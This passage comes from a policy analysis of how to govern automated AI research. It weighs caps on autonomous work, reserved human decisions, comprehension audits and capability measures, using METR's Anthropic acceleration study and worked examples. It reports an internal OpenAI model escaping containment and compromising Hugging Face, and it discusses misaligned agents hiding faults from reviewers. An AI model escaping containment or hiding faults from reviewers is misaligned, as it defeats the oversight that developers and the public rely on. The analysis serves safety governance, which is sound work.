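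Neither calculation depends on the 25% figure. As long as the cap binds, agents' output rises in proportion to people's, so progress will accelerate under a 10% cap if it would under a 50% cap. The size of the cap affects only how fast the developer is moving at the start.

### The criticality condition

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a compatible result with a different model. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from epidemics, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. His version is

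R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is the amount by which a small gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The term χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next model, since some results turn out to be wrong or are held up in review. The term σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If R is below 1, the effects die away.

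The autonomous share does not appear in this formula, and Burtsev explicitly distinguishes it from χ. χ is high in a laboratory where people are involved throughout but quickly evaluate AI-generated ideas and put the good ones into the next model. It is low if a laboratory's agents work alone and produce results that fail evaluation.

A cap could still affect χ indirectly. If a = 2, σ = 1 and χ = 0.6, then R is 1.2 and improvements compound. Suppose the cap creates a backlog of work waiting for people to direct or approve it, and χ falls to 0.45. R is then 0.9, and improvements no longer compound. But the developer would have a strong commercial reason to clear the backlog with better review tools. If that brought χ back to 0.6, R would return to 1.2 even if the share did not change.

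In Burtsev's basic model, more money, staff or computing power can speed up progress without changing R. So fast progress does not prove that improvement has become self-sustaining, and a system with R just above 1 may look ordinary at first. Once R is above 1, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly the effect builds. If R is 1.2, for example, an extra gain can grow by at most a factor of 1.2 per cycle, however much research the developer does in that cycle.

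Self-sustaining improvement may not last, either. In Burtsev's reference scenario, progress is twice as hard halfway to the limit of the current approach as it is at the start. If χ × a stays at 3 while σ rises from 2 to 4, R falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and it drops below 1 about a third of the way to the limit. A new architecture could move the limit and start the process again.

He also shows that improvements spreading between developers can raise R for the industry as a whole. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Neither would be self-sustaining alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. A regulator who checked each company separately would miss this, whether they measured the autonomous share or R itself.

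Burtsev's scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. He notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a very similar threshold from economic elasticities. This is some evidence that the condition has the right form, but it doesn't show whether the industry meets it. According to Burtsev, existing tests measure parts of the loop, such as how well agents replicate papers or run experiments, but not yet how much a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later work.

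### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic is the closest anyone outside a frontier company has come to observing the loop. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether bottlenecks would stop it from going further.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the study at length. METR got most of the data it asked for, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on agents, staff surveys and internal documents on autonomous research. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which kept to an agreed scope and left out particularly sensitive topics.

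The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, which is deliberately looser, is that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

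Judging whether AI progress has sped up depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. These newer models make it much harder to believe that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and that the rate of progress has otherwise stayed the same. As thezvi acknowledges, someone who looked only at released models could still argue this.

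The pace of progress could also have doubled because Anthropic bought more chips. METR's statement against this rules out only faster growth in training compute. Training compute could have kept growing at its usual pace and contributing its usual share of progress, but steady growth doesn't explain the doubling. The statement also covers only training, and a laboratory uses a great deal of computing power on experiments. METR examined experiment compute as a possible bottleneck and saw no sign that it, algorithms, training compute or data would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months. METR is not confident in that finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

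A change of method is the better rival explanation, at least for the start of the period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers can switch to such models without AI doing any of the research. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed a lot to the acceleration in late 2025, though it attributes most of today's acceleration to AI.

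Infobae reports other reasons for caution. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast. METR could also have erred in the other direction if automating more research tasks is about to speed up progress again.

Outsiders can't settle this because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it is hard to dismiss the result as something they went looking for. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so add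 to the risks that worry METR. His argument is reasonable, but a company protecting a commercial secret would also make it, and McCandlish says openly that commercial sensitivity was part of the reason for the redactions.

### The acceleration beside the autonomous share

METR's finding lets us roughly apply the speed-up bound to a real company. The pace rose by 90%. If about 80% of that rise came from AI, as METR estimates, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

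Anthropic's index put the share of work that Claude leads at 26% in August 2026. If AI assistance had made nobody faster at the work they still direct, that share would allow a speed-up of at most 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35, well below the estimate of 1.7. With the looser bottlenecks at θ = −1, the ceiling would be 1.8, which is just high enough to allow the estimate, but only if the share had been 26% all year and the agents had cost nothing. In February the share was under 1%, which gives a ceiling of about 1.02 even with the looser bottlenecks. If only fully autonomous work counts, the share was 0% and the ceiling is 1, meaning no speed-up.

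The two figures measure different things, so the comparison is only rough. The 26% is a rating for one month, while the 1.9 is a year-long trend in benchmark scores, which don't necessarily rise in proportion to the amount of research. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the acceleration came from people working faster with AI, which is also what Anthropic's staff told METR. In the earlier terms, the growth was mainly in h.

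A report in The Indian Express also supports this. In informal polls, staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The doubling is more believable than the 12-fold figure itself because both numbers came from the same sort of poll, though enthusiasm for a new model could explain some of the increase.

If a 25% cap on the work that Claude leads had been in force since October 2025, it would therefore have done very little. The share passed 25% only around August, after much of the year's acceleration had happened. Enforcing the cap that month would have cut the share from 26% to 25% and the simple ceiling from 1.35 to 1.33.

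### What Anthropic says about its own acceleration

Anthropic's own estimates have been slightly lower than METR's, and they have been rising. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document Anthropic published with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. Infobae reports that METR attributes its higher figure of 1.9 to including newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The three numbers may therefore reflect different cut-off dates more than any real disagreement.

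McCandlish says many of METR's conclusions match his own. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much. By his account, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could accelerate further by default. He has promised that Anthropic will report on the speed of its progress, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage risks as its models improve.

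Where Anthropic stands against its own thresholds is already in dispute. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, goes further. Based on the acceleration study and the policy, she thinks Anthropic appears to have passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, the company passed it while people were still directing most of the research.

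The cap may slow progress more in the future. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's index, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes near full automation by the end of that year. Extrapolating that far from six months of data is risky. But if agents would otherwise reach a share of 90%, a 25% cap would lower the ceiling from 10h to 1.33h, a factor of 7.5. AI assistance would then have to make people another 7.5 times faster for the developer to regain the speed it would have reached without the cap.

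## Check who makes the few decisions that matter most

Even if a cap slowed a developer down, it would not control which research the agents do alone. Critics argue that this matters more than the amount, because most research decisions can go wrong without much harm, while a few affect every later model. Those few are high-leverage, meaning that their effect on safety far exceeds the work they take. A high autonomous share may be tolerable if people make these decisions, but a low share offers little reassurance if agents make them.

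At least five kinds of decision in a frontier laboratory seem to qualify:

- What to train a new model to do. Developers shape a model by rewarding some outputs and not others, so whoever sets the rewards influences every copy of it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that flaws are costly to fix once they reach a trained model, because the developer has to retrain it, and that the developer may never detect them.
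- Which large training runs to start. A run can tie up a great deal of computing power for months and may produce a model with dangerous new abilities. It is much cheaper to call off beforehand.
- What access to give agents. Permission to use code, model files or the internet limits how much damage an agent can do, whether it is misaligned or just mistaken.
- Who judges whether a successor is safe. This is the last check on earlier mistakes, and an unreliable judge lets them through.
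- Which research to pursue. The choice determines how much effort goes into making models more capable and how much into controlling them.

None of these needs to take long. Widening an agent's permissions may take one line in a settings file.

People still appear to make most of these decisions. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI says that humans set its priorities, assess results and decide whether to develop or deploy a system. When the company sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, it found that they rarely did high-level planning. The British government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes the industry similarly, but adds that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects. People may still make these decisions because agents are not yet good enough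 at them. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes agents that ran hundreds of experiments unaided but struggled to decide which hypothesis deserved a week of computing time.

### 20 decisions out of 10,000

Suppose a developer makes 10,000 research decisions a month, and 20 of them are high-leverage. A bad choice on one of those 20 could do 1,000 times as much harm as a bad choice on a minor decision, so each has a harm weight of 1,000, and each of the other 9,980 has a weight of 1. The total weight is 20 × 1,000 + 9,980 = 29,980. These weights are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

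A 25% cap on decisions lets agents make 2,500 of them alone.

| Decisions that agents make alone | Autonomous share | Share of the harm weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 minor | 25% | 8% |
| 20 major and 2,480 minor | 25% | 75% |
| 20 major and no others | 0.2% | 67% |

An inspector who checked only the share could not tell the first developer from the second. A stricter cap would not solve this, because agents could still hold two-thirds of the weight at 0.2%.

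The second row is the worst case, and a sensible company would not choose it. If decisions went to agents at random, a 25% share would carry 25% of the weight on average, so the share would be a fair guide to the danger. Even then, agents would almost certainly make at least one of the 20 major decisions, because the chance of their missing all 20 is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%.

Companies delegate what agents do well, which at present means mostly minor decisions, so the share probably overstates how much of the weight agents now hold. But suppose the agents' judgement improves, and the developer gives them the 20 major decisions and takes back 20 minor ones. The weight agents hold rises from 8% to 75%, while the share stays at 25%.

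### What the agents can reach

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the nonprofit research organization RAND, describes access as a security problem that already exists. Research agents inside frontier laboratories have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models. Anyone who compromised one could subtly influence the development of future systems. A single compromised agent among the roughly 30,000 at work at Anthropic would account for very little of the autonomous share.

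An incident in July 2026 showed that agents can also do harm without an outside attacker. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes how a model that OpenAI used only internally broke out of the closed environment meant to hold it and compromised a third party without any human oversight. The third party was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In August, METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI paused some of its training work while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring.

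The harm came from what the agents could do and how well they were contained. OpenAI could have had the same breakout with agents doing 5% of its research or 50%, so a percentage cap would have been the wrong tool. A rule that only people may decide what agents can access addresses the problem more directly, but it might not have prevented the incident either, because people can get high-leverage decisions wrong. According to Field, OpenAI did not anticipate what the model did.

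### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but says his views are his own, makes a related argument in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He thinks the debate about recursive self-improvement confuses two things.

In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Metalsmiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. Ball considers this the normal pattern of technological progress. In strong recursion, a technology could plan and develop its successor autonomously, which as far as he knows has never happened. He thinks giving AI that power would be a bad idea however useful it was, and he supports laws to keep people in control "not just in name but in actual fact". But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because every frontier company's safety work depends on it.

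On this view, agents could do 90% of a developer's research without crossing the line, as long as people decided what the research was for. Ball applies the same reasoning to METR's measure of Anthropic's progress, which covers well-specified tasks. He suspects that human researchers very often specify those tasks, working towards objectives set by managers. He sees almost no evidence of strong recursion in what METR, Anthropic and OpenAI have published. METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own fits his reading.

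Ball's distinction is useful for assessing the danger of losing control but not the danger of speed. One of METR's criticisms of Anthropic's February risk report was that the company had overlooked how much research could accelerate before full automation. Ball accepts that weak recursion could soon bring the fastest gains in capability so far and make the leading systems considerably riskier. He would respond with outside evaluators inside the companies, disclosure of incidents, better cybersecurity and audits. His employer would presumably prefer those policies to a limit on its agents, so his conclusion deserves caution, though the distinction seems sound.

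It is less clear where weak recursion ends, because a manager's signature on an agent's research plan raises the same doubt here as it did for the 2024 red line. CSET describes a similar disagreement, in which some observers see the start of I. J. Good's feedback loop and others see people directing work done with ordinary software tools.

### Which decisions belong on the list

A regulator could enforce Ball's line by naming certain decisions and reserving them for people, but it would have to know in advance which decisions matter.

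Some of these decisions are easy to identify, such as whether to start a large training run, because the run has a start date and a bill. A research agenda is harder to trace because it may emerge from hundreds of small choices about which results to follow up, without anyone deciding on it at any one moment. Other decisions look minor until later. For example, an agent cleaning a training dataset might delete the examples that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the change would look like routine cleanup to anyone who saw it that day.

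AI researchers have similar doubts about fixed rules. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They invited 182 people, found through published papers, conference workshops, their own contacts and earlier interviewees' recommendations. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from nonprofits and other parts of industry. The interviewers asked how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and which risks and rules the researchers had in mind.

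This was not a representative poll. Field grouped the answers into themes without a second person to check him, and the team used Claude to classify people's positions for its charts. The interviews also predate most of the 2026 evidence. The headline result depends on how one counts. Field and colleagues report that 20 of the 25 people interviewed considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, while Bodkin and colleagues, using one of the study's charts, count 14 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk.

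The reasons researchers gave in the study are more useful than its totals. They disagreed about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments, and even supporters saw problems. A former frontier researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". One interviewee said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. A benchmark score is easy to check but may have little to do with runaway progress, while "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better but is hard to measure. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intrusive surveillance. Timing was also a problem, since a line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless.

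A 25% cap is a very concrete rule, but the worked example shows how poorly it can track the risk. A rule that people must decide what to train a model to do tracks the risk more closely, but an inspector would find it much harder to check.

Interviewees who distrusted red lines often preferred transparency. Five said so clearly, often unprompted, and Field and colleagues report that almost all the participants favoured transparency measures of some kind. A regulator would need this kind of transparency before writing a list. Sarma and colleagues know of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, but they find no systematic reporting on how much of each model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Without that reporting, an outsider can't check who makes the decisions.

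### Small changes can add up

A list also doesn't limit decisions that aren't on it. If people keep the 20 major decisions, agents may make all 9,980 minor ones, which are 99.8% of all decisions and carry 33% of the harm weight. That 33% is much better than the 75% possible under the cap, but only because minor decisions are nearly harmless in this example.

There are reasons to doubt that. The Decoder reports Anthropic's view that major shifts in AI design come years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental work of the kind Claude now handles well. Risk could build up the same way, through thousands of changes that each look acceptable. Agents running on the same model may also share its flaws, so their small errors could add up, while errors made by different people are more likely to cancel out. AISI notes that the more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation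 shapes the next. This is a good reason to watch the share of research done by AI, even if people still make the major decisions.

The result depends heavily on the weights. If a minor decision in the example carries a weight of 5 instead of 1, the total weight becomes 69,900. In the worst case, agents then hold 46% of it under a 25% cap and 71% under the list, so the cap is the better rule.

Agents can make 9,980 minor decisions under the list, compared with 20 major and 2,480 minor ones under the cap. The list therefore allows 7,500 more minor decisions but 20 fewer major ones. In the worst case, the list gives more protection if a major decision can do more than 375 times as much harm as a minor one (7,500 ÷ 20), and the cap gives more if the ratio is lower. Nobody knows the real ratio, and it probably varies a lot from one decision to another.

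### Approval without understanding

Reserving a decision for people achieves little if they approve whatever the agents recommend. Bodkin and colleagues say that approving AI-written output is meaningless if the reviewer doesn't understand it. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite Shen and Tamkin's randomized experiments on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, without significant efficiency gains on average.

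Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, which tests the people responsible for a piece of research and not the research itself. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Independent auditors with long-term access to the developer choose a contribution, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the way a model is trained. They study the records before telling the people responsible.
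2. The auditors call a meeting at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. As in a thesis defence, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers.
3. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one contributor must be able to answer on each important aspect, and the understanding should date from when the team approved the work.
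4. After a failure, the developer pauses work on the contribution and any release that depends on it until the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release systems. The team may appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force meanwhile.

If a quarter of a developer's contributions would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one. At a failure rate of 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. A small number of random audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but they would rarely cover the 20 major decisions. If each of the 10,000 decisions counted as a contribution, 17 random audits would have only about a 3% chance of including any of the 20. Auditors would also have to select contributions for their importance, which the proposal allows. They would have an advantage over a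 regulator with a fixed list because they choose after seeing the work.

Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations to find out whether human review is weakening. They compared early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026. The amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early 2024 rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for changes with no detected AI use.

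Reviewers still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use. So people kept approving code but commented on it less, as one would expect if approval were becoming a formality. But the comment rate is only a rough measure of attention, and its fall in both groups suggests that the volume of code may matter as much as who wrote it. Frontier companies may also review their own code differently.

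Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a frontier company. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot with 22 audits, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the time to set up access. That seems a small amount of time for a frontier company. A bigger limitation is that nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally understands. A team could know its code thoroughly, pass the audit and still have trained a model with a hidden goal. Auditors who rely on the developer for access or income might also be reluctant to fail it.

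### Whether a list would replace the cap

The table compares the two rules, alone and together, in the original example, with minor decisions back at a weight of 1. The last column shows the results if the regulator failed to list five of the 20 major decisions.

| Rule | Most weight agents could hold, complete list | Most weight agents could hold, five decisions missing |
|---|---|---|
| 25% cap alone | 75% | 75% |
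| List alone | 33% | 50% |
| List and 25% cap | 8% | 25% |

The list reduces exposure more than the cap does, even when a quarter of the major decisions are missing from it. Adding the cap then halves the remaining exposure, so a cap makes sense as insurance against a bad list.

However, this insurance takes up researchers' limited time. Suppose the developer has 90 researchers who each work 160 hours a month, or 14,400 hours in all. Under a 25% cap, they must direct at least 7,500 decisions, which leaves less than two hours for each. With only the list, they could spend 100 hours on each of the 20 major decisions and still have 12,400 hours left. A strict cap could therefore take attention away from the decisions that need it most, so anyone adding a cap to a list should probably set it fairly loosely.

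The list should therefore be the main rule for limiting the danger of agents shaping their successors, with the cap as a supplement, unless minor decisions turn out to be much more harmful than they look. Clymer and colleagues already ask developers to understand the safety-critical details of their systems. The list also needs some way to test that understanding, whether a comprehension audit or something better.

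A list can't replace the cap as protection against research moving too fast. If every decision took equally long and agents made 99.8% of them, research could run up to 500 times as fast by the simple bound, even with people making the other 20 at their old pace. People could slow research by refusing to start training runs, but the list doesn't require them to.

Reserving these decisions for people would burden companies little now, since they say people already make them, but that may change. Field's interviewees expected a later phase in which research goes better without human oversight. One professor in the study thought that companies would then try to remove the humans "by all means". A company's voluntary promise to keep people in charge of these decisions would be hardest to keep at that point, which is a reason to put the list into law before then.

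## Check how capable the agents are

Neither a percentage cap nor a list of reserved decisions changes as the agents become more capable. Critics object that a 25% share could therefore be harmless one year and dangerous two years later, without the developer exceeding the cap.

The objection is weakest on speed, because a cap on the volume of autonomous work limits how much that work can accelerate research, however capable the agents are. It is much stronger on sabotage and on humans losing their understanding of the research, because those risks depend on what an agent can do within the cap.

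### Better agents within the same allowance

The developer with 900 human-led units and 300 autonomous units a month has a 25% autonomous share, however long the tasks its agents can handle. If one unit is the work a skilled person does in an hour, agents that can only manage half-hour tasks hand back 600 results a month, and someone can check each one before the agent continues. Agents that can manage 12-hour tasks hand back 25 results for the same 300 hours of work, so people have far fewer natural points at which to notice that something has gone wrong.

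Mistakes may also become harder to see. Suppose the weaker agents make a serious mistake in 10% of their units, or 30 a month, and reviewers catch 95% of these. An average of 1.5 a month get through. Better agents should make fewer mistakes, so suppose the number halves to 15. If their work is also harder to follow and reviewers catch only 60%, six get through, four times as many as before.

The fault rate might fall further than that, but reviewers in this example now miss 40% of faults instead of 5%, so it would have to fall to an eighth of its old level for undetected faults to be as rare as before. The example also treats faults as accidents, whereas a misaligned agent that knew what reviewers look for could put its faults elsewhere.

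### How much the agents have changed

An agent can get much better at a task even though each attempt still counts as one task. In one test, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains an AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

The test leaves out most of what makes research hard. Claude is given the goal, and its answer can be checked by timing the code. It doesn't have to decide which part of a research programme deserves the effort. The 52-fold speedup is also a poor guide to the gain on a real training run, because a company has usually tuned its own training code already and there is probably much less waste left to remove.

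OpenAI's figures come from work that its researchers actually give to agents. They show how often agents finish the work without human help.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These gains compound when a project requires several tasks in a row. If it needs three of the shorter tasks, and success on one doesn't affect the next, agents would have finished it unaided about 1% of the time in March and about 10% of the time in October. Doubling the success rate on each task makes the whole project eight times as likely to succeed.

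OpenAI described its method in September. An AI classifier examines the agents' sessions, and the company sorts tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. It counts only tasks for which it can find a true outcome, leaves out those where the classifier was uncertain, and plots no point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. These exclusions could greatly affect the measured success rate. If the classifier could not decide on 30 of 100 tasks, and agents succeeded at 46% of the other 70, the real success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

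Naam, a futurist and science fiction author who doubts that AI is about to improve itself explosively, writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the company changed its method before the November report. The two reports' figures therefore shouldn't be joined into one series.

Researchers may also have changed what they delegate, a caveat Infobae attributes to OpenAI itself. In the November figures, agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers made equal numbers of each request, the average would be 52%. With four monitoring requests for every coding request, it would be 68%, even if the agents had not improved. The average can also understate improvement, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

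METR's time horizons avoid this problem because METR gives every model the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on each task, records how often the model succeeds, and fits a curve relating success to human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It doesn't measure how long the agent runs, and an agent may finish a task that takes people 12 hours in far less time.

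Horizons have grown faster than METR's own staff expected. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. By May, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

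These tasks leave out other parts of a working laboratory. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reviews the differences that METR itself lists. Software can score every task automatically, so agents seldom have to make value judgements. No task involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. An agent at Anthropic works among about 30,000 others and may share computing power with them, so it faces conditions the test barely covers.

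### Real research is harder than the tests

Naam finds that the horizon at 80% success is only about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal research tasks, even after adjusting upwards for ambiguous requests, impossible requests and broken tools. For Google he finds about nine minutes. By his account, Claude Mythos Preview managed four hours on METR's tasks at the same success rate, though he gave three hours in an earlier piece for the blog Noahpinion. That piece also reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided at just 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes.

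Part of the gap arises because METR uses the times of generally skilled programmers, and, as Naam acknowledges, an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even so, his comparison is strong evidence against forecasts in which agents already do months of research reliably on their own.

It is weaker evidence of whether a fixed share stays equally safe. A developer doesn't need 80% reliability when failures do little harm and are easy to recognize, because it can run several agents on the same problem. With four independent attempts at a two-to-four-hour task, the chance of at least one success was about 65% at March's success rate and is about 91% at October's. Reliability matters more when good answers are hard to tell from bad ones.

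Agents are still weak at that kind of work. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that rank highest on its capability index.

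The risk at 25% therefore depends on both the agent and the kind of work. Agents already seem to be contributing ideas as well as labour. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers who work on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change, Infobae reports.

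Those conversations would probably count as human-led work. If so, a cap on autonomous work would miss one of the clearest effects of rising capability.

### Can the share stand in for capability?

Supporters of the cap can reasonably reply that developers delegate more as agents improve, so a rise in the share of research they do already reflects rising capability, and a regulator who watches the share doesn't need a separate test. The share also covers agents that a company uses only internally, which outsiders may have had no chance to examine.

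OpenAI found that as Codex got better at working independently for long periods, users moved from short exchanges to longer and harder tasks. In May 2026, more than 70% of users gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. OpenAI researchers' use of agents rose steeply between March and October, while the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled.

Anthropic's index also rose as its models improved. The share of research that Claude leads went from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and between those months the company introduced several stronger models, including Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. A regulator who inferred from the index that the agents had improved would have been right.

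But the index would have been a poor guide to when the agents improved, or by how much. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the METR horizon rose from about five hours to about 12, yet in February the share still rounded to zero. Staff may have needed time to learn what the new model could do. Six months later the share was more than 26 times as high, though nobody claims Claude had become 26 times as capable. Delegation also depends on price, software, habit and trust.

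The share can even fall while capability stays the same. After the July breakout, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run agents in training, and activity dropped sharply, although its models were no less capable.

### Why the link would break under a cap

All of this evidence comes from companies that were free to delegate as much as they liked. Once a cap limited how much they could delegate, the share would no longer change with the agents' capability. In this invented example, each new model doubles the time horizon.

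| Model | Time horizon | Share with no cap | Share under a 25% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 hours | 5% | 5% |
| Second | 8 hours | 12% | 12% |
| Third | 16 hours | 25% | 25% |
| Fourth | 32 hours | 45% | 25% |
| Fifth | 64 hours | 70% | 25% |

Up to the third model, an inspector could estimate capability from the share. After that, the share stays at 25%, so the inspector can't use it to tell the third model from the fifth. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control.

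Agents could become much more capable in a year. OpenAI tracks its progress with its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* puts the recent gain at 16.4 points a year. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. If a cap held the share at 25% for a year without slowing progress, the agents doing that 25% could end the year with a horizon about ten times as long. Naam would object that real research horizons grow much more slowly than this, and OpenAI's data support him, but even a doubling would not appear in the share.

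Developers would also adapt. They could reserve their whole allowance for their best agents and the tasks where autonomy helps most. OpenAI saw something similar in August, when it restricted where staff could run its Astra model. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59%, but greater use of other models made up for about 85% of the fall. That was a security restriction, not a cap on autonomous work, but it shows how quickly a laboratory can redirect a scarce resource.

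A capped share would still provide one useful warning. A developer that reaches its limit has agents good enough to do a quarter of its research, which a regulator may not have known. After that, the regulator could get more warnings by asking about demand, for instance by repeating OpenAI's survey question about giving up headcount once every few months. If the median answer rose from 40% to 70%, the agents would probably have improved a lot. But the regulator would then be measuring how useful the agents are, and the share would add no information.

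### Capability is hard to measure too

One can also defend the cap by arguing that, although capability matters more, nobody can measure it well enough to use in a rule. If so, a flawed count of autonomous work may be better than a capability test that no longer works.

METR's results give this argument considerable support. In May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, it published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said they were not robust. Even the earlier estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of about 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

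According to Cotra, the estimates became so loose because the suite contains far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and METR has more often guessed the human times for the long ones instead of measuring them. The best models also complete nearly everything in the suite, so few tasks can distinguish one model from another. In April, Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

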